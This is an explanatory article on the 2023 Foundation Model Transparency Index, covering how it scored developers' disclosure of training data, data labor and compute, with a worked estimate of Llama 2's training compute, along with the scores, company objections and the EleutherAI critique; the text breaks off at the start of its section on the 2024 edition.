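# Disclosure of training data, data labor and compute in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index

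## How the index measured disclosure of data, labor and compute

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they tell the public about their models. Eight researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton published its first edition in October 2023. It covers foundation models, which are large AI models, such as GPT-4 or Llama 2, that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The researchers answered 100 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, about what each of ten developers disclosed. A developer's score is the number of yes answers.

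The researchers built the index because they thought developers were growing more secretive as their models spread. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) pointed to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the company declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or how it built the dataset. They feared a repeat of social media, where, they argued, years of opacity led to harms such as the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. In *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), project leader Rishi Bommasani said that without transparency, "regulators can't even pose the right questions" about copyright, labor or energy. The index's method comes from social science. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, also breaks a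 broad concept into measurable parts and combines them. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) later published the study in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

The team picked established companies with influential models, and aimed to include both startups and large firms, with a range of release strategies. It scored each company on one flagship model, which the researchers judged to be its most prominent or capable. The ten were OpenAI (GPT-4), Anthropic (Claude 2), Google (PaLM 2), Meta (Llama 2), Amazon (Titan Text), Cohere (Command), AI21 Labs (Jurassic-2), Inflection (Inflection-1), Stability AI (Stable Diffusion 2) and Hugging Face (BLOOMZ). All the models produce text except Stable Diffusion 2, which generates images. BLOOMZ came out of BigScience, a year-long open collaboration that Hugging Face started and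 led. Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, class Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI as open developers because anyone can download the weights (the learned parameters) of their flagship models. They class the other seven as closed.

### The upstream questions

The 100 indicators fall into three domains. The upstream domain (32 indicators) covers the ingredients and processes used to build the model, the model domain (33) covers the model's properties, such as size, capabilities and risks, and the downstream domain (35) covers how the developer distributes the model and what happens once people use it. The researchers drew the indicators from earlier papers that had called for disclosure on each point, and settled the final list with outside academics.

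Six subdomains make up the upstream domain:

- Data, 10 indicators
- Data Labor, 7
- Data Access, 2: whether outsiders can query the training data, and whether they can get at it directly
- Compute, 7
- Methods, 4: the stages of training, the objective of each stage, the software frameworks, and any other dependencies
- Data Mitigations, 2: steps to deal with personal information and with copyrighted material in the data

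Data, Data Labor and Compute thus account for 24 of the 32 points, so the results depend a good deal on how the researchers defined them. This section uses the 2023 definitions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a later edition, set stricter requirements for several indicators.

The Data questions start with quantity. A developer earns the point for data size by giving an amount in a suitable unit, such as words, images or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). One significant figure is enough, so "4 trillion tokens" passes. To earn the point for sources, the developer has to break the data down into recognizable websites, databases or providers. Bommasani and colleagues rule out in advance the phrases "sourced from the Internet" and "licensed sources". In *Llama 2*, Meta's paper on its model, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported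 2 trillion tokens of training data, which earned the size point. They described that data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, which did not earn the sources point.

A third indicator measures whether developers give some description of the people who created the data. The researchers accept many kinds of answer, such as the share of contributors who are European, native English speakers or professional artists. Because it is hard to identify who wrote text scraped from the web, they accept a list of general sources for that material. For data that a developer buys, licenses or collects, they expect a reasonable attempt to describe the people behind it.

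Four more questions cover how the developer chose its data sources, how it curated the data (for example, by cleaning or annotating it), whether it augmented the data with synthetic data or by other means, and how it filtered out harmful content. The standard is lenient, because a partial account of source selection earns the point, and a developer that reports doing no curation, augmentation or filtering earns those points too.

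The last three Data indicators cover copyright status, license status and personal information. For each, the developer must tie its answer to some breakdown of the data, though the answer need not be complete by legal standards. A developer that admits its data contains personal information gets the point regardless of what it does about privacy. A company that refuses to break down its training data in any way therefore cannot earn the points for sources, creators, copyright, licenses or personal information, which make up half the subdomain.

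Data labor is the human work, paid or unpaid, of creating, labeling, cleaning or checking the data. For the first of the seven data labor indicators, a developer must make a reasonable best effort to state which phases of the data pipeline involve such work. It must also name the organization that directly employs the workers, though it need not disclose other details of the arrangement. It must disclose the workers' locations, but only by country. To earn the point for instructions, it must publish the instructions it gave workers for most of the phases that involve them.

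The wages indicator requires a developer to disclose what it pays its workers but sets no rule about units or precision. A developer that reports paying them nothing still gets the point. A developer can likewise score on labor protections by disclosing them, such as a protocol to limit psychological harm to people who label violent material, or by stating that it has none. The seventh indicator extends beyond labor and requires the developer to name all third parties involved in developing the model or state that there were none.

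Compute is the computation that goes into building a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a basic arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The compute indicators are the most numerical of the three groups. For compute usage, development time, energy and carbon emissions, the researchers want a figure to at least one significant digit. They also want the developer to make clear what the figure covers, because a compute total might describe one training run or also include failed runs, tuning experiments and auxiliary models. For hardware, the developer must give both the type and the number of chips used for the model in question, as in "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs"; giving only the type earns no point. The remaining two points are for naming the owner of the hardware and for discussing environmental effects other than carbon emissions, such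 as the use of water to cool data centers.

### From public documents to a score

The researchers scored only what developers themselves had made public as of September 15, 2023. They first collected each developer's main documents on its flagship model. Then they searched the developer's website through Google, combining the model's name with set keywords for each indicator, and read the first ten results. They used private browser windows so that personalization would not skew the results, and archived the pages they relied on.

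Two researchers then scored every developer on every indicator independently. Each recorded a 0 or a 1, the source, and a written justification. Across the 1,000 pairs of developer and indicator, the two agreed 85.2% of the time, which leaves 148 disagreements. Raw agreement flatters scorers who have only two options, since they would often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

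Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for agreement between the two scorers, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Based on this kappa and the raw agreement rate, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the pairs, and the scorers closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between that and perfect agreement. By a common convention, this counts as "substantial" agreement. It is good evidence that two people could read the definitions in much the same way, but not that these were the right 100 questions. Most disagreements arose because one scorer had missed a document or because the two had read a fine point of a definition differently, and the scorers resolved them by discussion.

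Next the team sent each company its 100 provisional scores, with sources and justifications, and gave it two business weeks to contest them. Companies had to cite information that was already public on September 15, so they could not gain a point by publishing something new. All ten companies replied, and eight disputed particular scores, mostly without success. The researchers then checked everything again and published the scores with their reasons.

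Throughout the index, a developer generally gets the point if it explicitly states that it does not do something, but not if it is silent. A company that writes "we do not filter our training data for harmful content" would generally get the point, while a company with an excellent filter that it never mentions would not. Kevin Klyman, the project's co-lead, told Stanford HAI that if the search found nothing on an indicator, "then the company hasn't been transparent about it." Bommasani said that the index does not grade conduct, so a developer that admitted to paying less than a living wage would still earn the point.

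In principle, then, a developer with poor practices could score well by disclosing them. Hardly any did, and Bommasani and colleagues call explicit denials of this kind "exceedingly rare". A zero in the index therefore nearly always means that the developer was silent or vague, and it does not show whether the underlying practice is good or bad.

### A worked example: the compute behind Llama 2

Llama 2 earned four of the seven Compute points, and the three it missed show how literally the researchers applied their definitions. The figures come from the paper by Touvron and colleagues. A GPU-hour is one hour of running a GPU, the type of chip developers use for training.

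| Indicator | What Meta published | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Compute usage | No FLOP total | 0 |
| Development duration | GPU-hours for each model; training dates of January to July 2023 | 1 |
| Compute hardware | Chip type (Nvidia A100, 80 GB), but not how many | 0 |
| Hardware owner | Meta's own clusters for pretraining | 1 |
| Energy usage | GPU-hours and watts per GPU | 1 |
| Carbon emissions | 291.42 tons of CO₂ equivalent for the largest model, 539 for the whole family | 1 |
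| Broader environmental impact | A remark that making the chips could add to the carbon footprint | 0 |

Although Llama 2 missed the first point, a reader can get quite close to the missing number. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb for models of this type puts training at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 to run the token through the model and 4 to work out how each parameter should change. That gives

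6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The hardware figures provide a check on the first estimate. Meta reported 1,720,320 GPU-hours for this model, or about 6.2 billion GPU-seconds. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision usual in training, so the chips could have done no more than about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first estimate is 43% of this ceiling. Large training runs never reach the ceiling because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and 43% is a plausible rate. The hardware figures therefore support the estimate that pretraining took a little under 10²⁴ FLOP.

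Meta received no point because the researchers required a developer to state the information or refer to it explicitly, and Meta did neither. Bommasani and colleagues were surprised that no developer reported its compute in FLOP precisely enough, and noted that several had published the information needed to estimate it or set an upper bound.

The scorers were less strict about energy than about compute. Meta gave no total in megawatt-hours either, so a reader has to multiply 1,720,320 GPU-hours by 400 watts to get about 688 megawatt-hours. Touvron and colleagues warn that the wattage is a rated maximum, not a measurement, and that they left out cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. One plausible defense of the difference in scoring is that the energy calculation uses only two numbers from Meta's table, whereas the FLOP estimate needs a rule of thumb or a chip specification from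 another source.

Their strictness was still partly justified. The rule of thumb ignores a few percent of the arithmetic, which could be enough to change the rounded answer from 8 × 10²³ to 9 × 10²³, and the definition requires precision to one significant figure. More importantly, the estimate covers only the pretraining of one finished model. It leaves out the smaller models in the family, the later fine-tuning for conversation (some of which Meta ran on rented cloud hardware) and any runs that Meta abandoned, and only Meta could supply those figures.

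## What the 2023 scores showed, and the authors' case for more disclosure

The ten developers averaged 37 points out of 100, and Meta scored highest, with 54. They averaged 7.2 points out of 32, or 22.5%, on the upstream indicators. The averages for the other two domains were almost twice as high, at 42.7% for the model indicators and 44.9% for the downstream ones. The table below ranks the developers by upstream points, using the scores that Bommasani and colleagues published.

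| Developer | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 21 (66%) | 16 (48%) | 16 (46%) | 53 |
| Stability AI | 16 (50%) | 13 (39%) | 18 (51%) | 47 |
| Meta | 14 (44%) | 22 (67%) | 18 (51%) | 54 |
| OpenAI | 7 (22%) | 20 (61%) | 21 (60%) | 48 |
| Google | 6 (19%) | 15 (45%) | 19 (54%) | 40 |
| Anthropic | 5 (16%) | 15 (45%) | 16 (46%) | 36 |
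| Cohere | 3 (9%) | 16 (48%) | 15 (43%) | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | 0 (0%) | 11 (33%) | 14 (40%) | 25 |
| Inflection | 0 (0%) | 7 (21%) | 14 (40%) | 21 |
| Amazon | 0 (0%) | 6 (18%) | 6 (17%) | 12 |

The eight companies that contested scores disputed 8.75 each on average and gained only 1.25 points.

Developers' scores varied more on the upstream indicators than on the others. Upstream scores ranged from 0 to 21, while nine of the ten developers earned between 14 and 21 points downstream. Meta ranked first overall because of its upstream score. On the other 68 indicators, it earned 40 points and OpenAI earned 41.

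### Correcting the common summary

Most accounts of the index report that developers are least open about how they build their models. Kevin Klyman made this point in Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). The project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), calls data, labor and compute "blind spots across developers". Bommasani and colleagues wrote in their paper that scores were "consistently the worst" in the upstream domain.

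That is true of the average and of eight developers, but not of Hugging Face or Stability AI. Upstream was Hugging Face's best domain by a wide margin. Stability AI did worst on the model indicators, and its upstream and downstream percentages were nearly equal. The Axios article also lists model size among the ingredients that developers hide, and only Meta and Hugging Face disclosed it. However, the index counts size as a model indicator, so it doesn't affect the upstream scores.

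Among the 13 larger subdomains that the researchers compared, Impact scored lowest, below data, labor and compute. Developers earned 11% of the points on its seven questions, which cover downstream matters such as how many people use a model and in which countries. The paper calls this the worst score in the index, but a two-question subdomain on the time and computation needed to run a model scored 10%. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the follow-up study, gives a fuller summary of the first edition, listing the 11% for impact alongside the 17% for labor and compute. Rishi Bommasani told Lazzaro (2023), in *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*, that he had expected companies to be opaque, but they disclosed even less than expected about data and compute, and almost nothing about labor practices or downstream impact.

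The paper also contains two slips about the upstream results. One is in the list of six upstream indicators that no developer met. The text lists data creators, data licenses, copyrighted data, copyright mitigations, compute usage and broader environmental impact. In the table of scores, however, BLOOMZ has the point for copyright mitigations, and the sixth unmet indicator is personal information in the data. The table is almost certainly right, because the paper gives the average for the Data Mitigations subdomain as 25%, or 5 of the 20 available points. Four of those five points are for privacy, so the fifth must be BLOOMZ's point for copyright.

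The other slip is the upstream median, which the text gives as 3.5. The median of ten scores lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, here Google's 6 and Anthropic's 5, so it should be 5.5. The stated median for the model domain, 12.5, should be 15. Neither error changes the ranking of the domains, because the corrected medians are 17% upstream, 45% for the model domain and 46% downstream. Bommasani and colleagues left the table and both slips unchanged in the 2025 journal version.

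### Data, labor and compute, question by question

Developers earned 20 of the 100 available points for Data (ten developers, ten questions), and most of those points were for describing what they had done to the data:

- Six developers described how they curated it.
- Four gave its size, four covered augmentation, and four explained how they filtered out harmful content.
- One, Hugging Face, named the sources of its data and explained how it chose them.
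- None earned a point for data creators, copyright status, license status or personal information.

Across all ten developers, the five questions that require some breakdown of the data produced one point out of a possible 50.

Bommasani and colleagues credit Hugging Face with documenting creators, licenses and personal information for ROOTS, the text used to train an earlier model called BLOOM. Hugging Face had not done the same for the data it added when it trained BLOOM further to make BLOOMZ.

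For Data Labor, the total was 12 points out of 70, or 17%. BLOOMZ received six of those points, missing only the one for labor protections. It scored well partly because volunteers contributed data to the project. A project with unpaid contributors can answer the question about wages without embarrassment, while a company that hires annotators through contractors may have more to lose by answering.

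Four companies earned the other six points. Meta disclosed where it used human labor and published its instructions to annotators. Anthropic earned points for disclosing instructions and wages, OpenAI for labor protections and Stability AI for naming its outside partners. Only Hugging Face identified the workers' employers or the countries they worked in. Bommasani told IEEE Spectrum that labor in AI is "habitually opaque", and that developers of these models were even more secretive. The magazine also noted concern that companies were outsourcing the work to low-wage workers in places like Kenya.

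Developers earned 12 of the 70 points for Compute, the same total as for Data Labor, but the points were distributed differently. Meta and Stability AI earned four points each, and four other developers earned one each. Five developers named the owner of their hardware. Two gave the development time, two the type and number of chips, and two the carbon emissions, while only Meta gave enough information to establish its energy use. No developer earned the points for total computation or for wider environmental effects. Despite the equal totals, labor is the more neglected topic, because without BLOOMZ, the other nine developers earned 17% of the points for Compute but under 10% of those for Data Labor.

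BLOOMZ scored only one point for Compute, which seems low for a project that was so open about everything else. Researchers had studied BLOOM's carbon footprint in unusual detail, including the emissions from making the hardware. But the index scored BLOOMZ, and Bommasani and colleagues found that the documentation did not cover the additional effects of turning BLOOM into BLOOMZ, a problem they call "documentation transience". EleutherAI, an open-model research group, disputes several of BLOOMZ's zeros, including the one for hardware ownership.

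### The gap between open and closed developers

The three open developers averaged 53% on the upstream indicators (17 points), while the seven closed developers averaged 9% (3 points). The gap was much smaller in the model domain, where open developers averaged 51% and closed ones 39%, and in the downstream domain, where they averaged 49% and 43%. Overall, open developers scored about 20 points higher on average, and 14 of those points came from the upstream domain.

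| Subdomain | Open average | Closed average |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 47% | 9% |
| Data Labor | 43% | 6% |
| Data Access | 67% | 0% |
| Compute | 43% | 6% |
| Methods | 92% | 29% |
| Data Mitigations | 67% | 7% |

Most of the gap comes from documentation, which a closed developer could publish while keeping its weights private. Publishing weights earns no upstream points. Hugging Face and Stability AI earned the two Data Access points by giving outsiders access to their data, but Meta earned neither. The gap remains without BLOOMZ, since Meta and Stability AI averaged 47%.

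The three open developers are a small, well-resourced sample, and Bommasani and colleagues warn against concluding that all open developers are more transparent than closed ones.

### The argument for disclosure

The researchers' case for more upstream disclosure has three steps:

1. Facts about data, labor and compute bear on copyright, privacy, the treatment of workers and the environment.
2. Rival developers already disclose many of these facts.
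3. Disclosure is therefore feasible, and unlikely to do serious harm to a developer's business.

The first step is the easiest to accept. Copyright holders were already suing AI companies in 2023, and Stability AI had argued publicly that American fair-use law protects training on copyrighted works. A writer who wants to know whether a company trained on their books needs information that no developer disclosed well enough to earn a point. A labor regulator would want to know who employs the annotators and in which country, and someone studying AI's climate effects needs energy and emissions figures. Shayne Longpre, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that journalists and scientists in particular need to understand the data that powers these systems.

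The researchers acknowledge that companies may report more about their workers and emissions without improving working conditions or polluting less. They also worry that firms could offer transparency as a substitute for rules on conduct. But they argue that outsiders need these facts before they can decide what to change.

At least one developer met 82 of the 100 indicators, and two or more met 71, so a company could improve its score greatly by copying its competitors. The researchers infer that such disclosure, though it may have some drawbacks for companies, is "unlikely to cause serious damage to their business". Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the team had tried to choose indicators that mostly do not conflict with competitive interests. The researchers also suspect that some companies are silent on certain topics because nobody there has considered whether to disclose them.

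### How much do rivals really disclose?

The figure of 82 covers the whole index, including some very easy questions, such as whether a model takes text or images as input. The equivalent figure for the upstream domain is still high, at 26 of 32, but it includes BLOOMZ. That model came from a research collaboration that relied partly on volunteers, so it is weak evidence of what a company selling access to its model can disclose without harming its business. The next table counts the indicators that at least one developer met, first among all ten developers, then without BLOOMZ, then among the closed developers only.

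| Subdomain | Indicators | Met by anyone | Met by anyone besides BLOOMZ | Met by any closed developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Data Labor | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Data Access | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compute | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Methods | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Data Mitigations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **32** | **26** | **21** | **13** |

A closed developer that matched every upstream disclosure made by any other closed developer would score 13 out of 32, one point less than Meta. The best score among closed developers was OpenAI's 7, so this would be a large improvement for all of them. The researchers are therefore right that closed developers could disclose more without going beyond what their closest competitors publish.

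These precedents are scarcest on the topics that make disclosure worthwhile. Four of the 13 precedents concern training methods. No closed developer earned a point for naming its data sources, for any of the three copyright and license indicators, for the employers or locations of its workers, or for energy or carbon emissions. The strongest precedents are on labor, but each comes from a single company. Anthropic earned the point for wages, and OpenAI earned the one for labor protections.

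Meta and Stability AI add eight more indicators, which deserve more weight than BLOOMZ's because both companies compete with the closed developers. Between them they earned points for development time, chips, energy and carbon emissions. Since Meta has published its emissions, it is hard to argue that doing so would be too damaging for any AI company. A closed company could reply that it would reveal more than Meta did. Meta let anyone download Llama 2 and had already published its size, so figures for GPU-hours and energy revealed little more. If a company keeps its model's size and training compute secret, competitors could use the same figures to calculate an upper bound on the compute, as they can for Llama 2.

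Just because one company can disclose wages and another can disclose emissions does not mean that either could disclose both. Hugging Face was the only developer to meet more than half of the upstream indicators. Six of them, including those on copyright, licenses and personal information, have no precedent because no developer met them.

The evidence from rivals therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. It is good evidence that companies could say more about their methods, data processing and labor practices, and fair evidence that they could say more about emissions. It shows little about how much harm companies would face from disclosing data sources or copyright status, which they may have commercial or legal reasons to withhold.

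The researchers make other arguments for those harder items. They ask developers to state what they are withholding and why, and to give regulators the information they will not publish. They also suggest independent audits under non-disclosure agreements, though they do not think audits can always replace public disclosure. And they argue that legislation could solve a collective-action problem. A developer that discloses more than its competitors might attract extra regulatory scrutiny or deter investors, but it would lose much less if its competitors had to disclose the same things.

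This argument for legislation is strongest where no company has yet been willing to disclose first, and it does not depend on what rivals currently do. But the researchers also concede that voluntary disclosure can be costly, and they do not propose that governments require all 100 items. They warn that broad requirements could do substantial harm if lawmakers ignored differences in developers' business models and financial resources.

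## Why developers and open-model researchers objected

Companies that objected to the index defended keeping some facts private or complained that the index's researchers had judged them too early. Researchers who build open models had nearly opposite objections. They argued that the scoring was too lenient toward companies and gave too little credit for releasing data and weights.

### How the companies replied

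All ten companies responded to their provisional scores, and all but Google and AI21 Labs contested some of them. Bommasani and colleagues report that the other eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points. That is 70 challenges and ten added points in total, or about one point for every seven challenges. The added points raised the average score across all ten companies by one point.

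Many of the challenges exposed misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, so the researchers tightened their definitions and justifications. Few challenges succeeded, but the people who had assigned the scores also ruled on the appeals, so the rejections don't prove that the companies were wrong. The researchers promised to keep the correspondence private, so outsiders cannot tell which scores the companies disputed.

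The companies said little in public. Amazon, which came last, told Axios that Titan Text was "still in private preview" and that it was too early to judge its transparency before general release. Meta declined to comment, and OpenAI did not respond.

Amazon's complaint is fair for some downstream questions. Titan Text had no public user interface by the September 15 cutoff, so Amazon could not earn the two points for information shown to users in such an interface. The complaint is weaker for the upstream questions. By the time a company lets selected customers try a model, it has already gathered data and used a great deal of compute. It could describe that work then, even if it would rather wait for the launch. Amazon's low score also does not explain the low upstream average. Without Amazon, that average rises from 22.5% to 25%, still well below the other nine developers' averages of 45%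 on the model indicators and 48% on the downstream ones.

### Competition, lawsuits and safety

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its main reasons for withholding details of GPT-4's design and training data. Axios reported that leading companies in general were citing the same two reasons. The Stanford Daily's *The price of competition?* (2023) also reports that companies worried about lawsuits and the loss of secrecy had pushed back against the index, though it does not name them.

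The competitive argument against disclosure is that rivals would get the results of a developer's research for free. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and some of that money goes into learning which data to choose, how to clean it and how much compute to use. Even a rough figure might help a rival decide which approaches were worth an expensive trial.

The legal argument is mainly about copyright. A company that lists its data sources may give potential plaintiffs the evidence they need to sue, while a competitor that discloses nothing is harder to accuse. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that closed developers may see a legal risk in disclosure. The same argument could apply to personal information and privacy law.

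A company could object on safety grounds that a detailed recipe for a powerful model would help less careful developers build one. Disclosure might also speed up a race among companies to outdo what the others have just revealed. This argument is strongest for methods that make a model more capable.

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each reason, at its strongest, could justify silence on different upstream topics.

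| Topic | Competition | Legal risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data size, selection and curation | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Data sources | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Copyright, licenses and personal information | Weak | Strong | None |
| Data workers' employers, locations and wages | Weak | Weak | None |
| Total compute, chips and development time | Strong | None | Moderate |
| Energy and carbon emissions | Moderate | None | Weak |
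| Hardware owner and water use | Weak | None | None |
| Training methods | Strong | None | Moderate |

Companies have difficulty justifying their silence on wages. An hourly rate does not reveal how many hours of labeling a company bought or what the workers did, and Anthropic disclosed enough about pay to earn the point. A company might still fear that rivals would outbid it for skilled annotators, or it might have signed a confidentiality clause with a contractor, but embarrassment is a likelier reason for silence. Bommasani and colleagues concede that openness about internal practices can bring criticism and bad press in the short term, though they expect it to build trust later. Bad press can hurt a company, but that harm is unrelated to trade secrets or safety.

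Energy use is harder to judge, because a rival could use it to work out an upper limit on compute, as anyone can with Llama 2's GPU-hours. A company with good reason to hide its compute therefore has some reason to hide its energy use too. It could make its compute harder to infer by reporting one energy total for the whole project, including failed runs and experiments. Water use is easier to judge. A developer could earn the point for broader environmental impact with an incomplete discussion and no figures, but none did.

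The legal argument is the hardest to weigh because the facts that might expose a company to a lawsuit are the same ones a writer or artist would need to find out whether they had a claim. A company can meet the indicator without admitting that it broke the law. It can say that its data includes copyrighted work and still maintain, as Stability AI did, that training on it is lawful. But a cautious lawyer would probably advise against volunteering the information during a lawsuit, even if a rival had disclosed it.

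Bommasani told The Stanford Daily that the index was "asking for fairly basic information", and that such a low bar reduced the conflict between transparency and competition. That is a good answer on working conditions or water use, but it is less convincing on compute, where competitors would like to know even a basic, rounded figure.

OpenAI's open refusal also exposed an inconsistency in the scoring rules. In their list of limitations, Bommasani and colleagues write that they award points to developers that "explicitly disclose that they do not share information about a particular indicator". Read literally, this rule would have earned OpenAI points for compute and hardware, since its technical report states that it gives no details about either. But GPT-4 scored zero for compute usage and for the type and number of chips. It seems that a developer could earn a point by denying that it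 did something, but not by refusing to discuss it. That is more sensible than the written rule, which would let a company score well by listing what it won't disclose.

### The open-model researchers' critique

The most detailed public criticism came from people who wanted more disclosure. Lambert (2023) published it on October 26 in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, written with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. EleutherAI hosts a revised version. The four disclosed that they had worked on the BLOOMZ project or belonged to institutions involved in it. Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, who helped write the index, had also contributed to BigScience.

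The critics' broadest objection was that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than transparency as researchers understand it. They pointed to questions about banning users, handling appeals and counting the people a model affects. A company that runs a paid service can answer these, but a group that releases a model for anyone to download often cannot. The critics counted more than ten questions that did not apply to BLOOMZ.

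Bommasani and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They deliberately included what happens after release, and they argued that an open developer could be fully transparent by saying how far it monitors use, if at all. In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, they told the critics that they would award points to a developer for disclosing that it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later ask about. The critics have a point, particularly since BLOOMZ came out in 2022, before the index existed.

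The critics' examples, however, are almost all downstream questions. The upstream questions apply to research groups as well as companies, because both have data sources, workers and chips. The index also comes closest to the critics' idea of transparency in the upstream domain, where the three open developers took the top three places.

The critics also found some of the upstream points too easy to earn. GPT-4 received half of the points for training methods, but the critics thought OpenAI had revealed nothing of substance about how it trained the model. They wrote that GPT-4 deserved a zero from a research perspective. Bommasani and colleagues admit that they set a low bar and usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point. This mostly helped developers that disclosed a little, so a stricter standard would probably have made the upstream average even lower.

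### Did the researchers miss what BLOOMZ had disclosed?

EleutherAI argues that the scorers overlooked facts in papers that BLOOMZ's documentation linked to. Its clearest example is hardware ownership, for which BLOOMZ received no point, although the critics say that its paper identifies the owner. The model card for BLOOM, the earlier model, names Jean Zay, a public supercomputer provided by the French government, according to a copy in the documentation of the software library PaddleNLP. That card does not establish who owned the hardware used to turn BLOOM into BLOOMZ. But the index's definition accepts a national supercomputer as an owner, so the zero was a mistake if the BLOOMZ paper names one.

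The critics went further and wrongly suggested that the researchers did not count open-access papers at all. Llama 2 earned its compute points from Meta's paper, and the scoring rules accept information in a document that the developer explicitly points to. The example does suggest that the keyword search could miss things. From the 2024 edition on, Bommasani and colleagues asked developers to submit the information themselves.

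The critics write that Bommasani and colleagues marked BLOOMZ as not sharing details of its data. In fact, the model missed only the four Data points that no developer earned. The critics also say that the model card links to documentation that also covers the data added for BLOOMZ, which the researchers had found poorly documented.

The critics thought BLOOM should have been the flagship model, because BigScience built it to demonstrate transparent development. Scoring BLOOM would also have avoided the problem of its documentation not carrying over to BLOOMZ. They also objected to treating BLOOMZ as Hugging Face's model, since only 4 of its paper's 19 authors were affiliated with the company, though the index paper explains that BigScience built BLOOMZ.

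Even if the critics were right about every upstream point that BLOOMZ missed, the main finding would hold. BLOOMZ's upstream score would rise from 21 points to 32, and the total for all ten developers from 72 to 83. The upstream average would then be about 26%, still easily the lowest of the three domains. The gap between open and closed developers would widen, because the open average would rise from 53% to 65%.

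The critics say they found similar errors for other models, though their examples concern BLOOMZ. One overlooked acknowledgment explains little of the gap between the upstream average and the model domain's. To close that gap, the researchers would have to have missed about 65 points, more than a quarter of all the upstream zeros they gave.

The critics scored BLOOMZ at 85%, compared with its official score of 53. If that means 85 of the same 100 points, at least 21 of the 32 extra points must come from outside the upstream domain, because BLOOMZ had only 11 upstream points left to gain. The change would put Hugging Face far ahead of Meta, instead of one point behind. It would therefore affect the overall ranking much more than the finding about data, labor and compute.

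The rescoring also contained errors. Lambert's original version put the figure at 87% and complained that BLOOMZ had lost points for not disclosing its workers' wages and locations, but the published scores show that it received both points. The revised version drops that passage, although a later paragraph still refers to it. The revision also corrects the claim that the index gave no credit for releasing weights.

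### Data access and rented computers

The critics thought two points out of 100 was far too little for releasing training data, which lets other people check a developer's claims. Making the weights available earned one more point, so they calculated that the two most fundamental forms of openness were worth three points in total. The index's authors replied privately that releasing weights helped a developer earn points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six.

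Stability AI's scores support the complaint about data. The company let outsiders examine its training data directly, but earned no points for identifying the data's sources or their copyright status. Without the two points it earned for data access, it would have tied with Meta at 14 points on the upstream questions, although Meta had neither released its data nor named its sources. People who have the data can investigate many questions that the developer never thought to answer.

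Access can't fully replace documentation. A specialist can search billions of images or pages, but a writer or a labor regulator probably can't, and searching the data won't show what an annotator was paid. The index could reasonably give access more weight while keeping the written questions. The critics were not entirely consistent on this, since elsewhere they cite the two data-access questions as an example of asking one question twice and so giving it extra weight.

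EleutherAI also objects to the questions on energy and carbon because a small firm that rents computers from a cloud provider may not be able to find out how much energy it used. This is true of measured energy, but Meta earned its energy point without measuring. A firm that rented 500 chips for 30 days would know it had paid for 360,000 chip-hours, which at 400 watts per chip is 144 megawatt-hours. Carbon is harder to estimate because the firm would also need to know where the computers were and how electricity was generated there.

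### Appeals, rankings and the advantage of size

The critics complained that the paper did not report how much the scores changed after companies contested them, but it does, though only as the averages given above. They also asked for a public record of each change. This was reasonable, since the record would have shown readers whether the appeals concerned missed documents or how to interpret a definition, but the researchers' promise of privacy would have made it hard to publish.

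They also wanted error bars to reflect the cases in which the two scorers initially disagreed. There were 148 such cases, about 15 per developer, so a one-point difference, such as the one between Meta and Hugging Face, means very little. The 14-point upstream gap between open and closed developers is much more reliable.

Finally, the critics called the index a "pay-to-win game", in which a large company could hire people to write a document for every question without changing anything that mattered. The 2023 upstream scores do not fit that pattern, since Amazon and Google scored far below BigScience's BLOOMZ. But companies did not yet have a published list of questions to work through, so these scores cannot rule out the problem in later editions.

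The index team does not appear to have published a separate reply to the critique. According to Lambert, Longpre privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite them. The 2025 journal version adds a limitation close to the critics' argument, without citing them. Bommasani and colleagues now say that companies with larger legal teams or more staff to write documentation are likely to score better, and that readers should be careful not to hold this against smaller companies.

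## What the 2024 and 2025 editions show about the dispute

### Would companies disclose more if asked?

The 2023 scores could not show whether companies left information undisclosed because disclosure would hurt them or because nobody had asked for it. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked 19 developers for transparency reports covering each of the 100 indicators, and 14 sent them. The indicators and the standard for awarding each point stayed the same, but a developer could now get credit for information it first published in its report. Developers also chose their own flagship models, so they could pick ones they had documented well.

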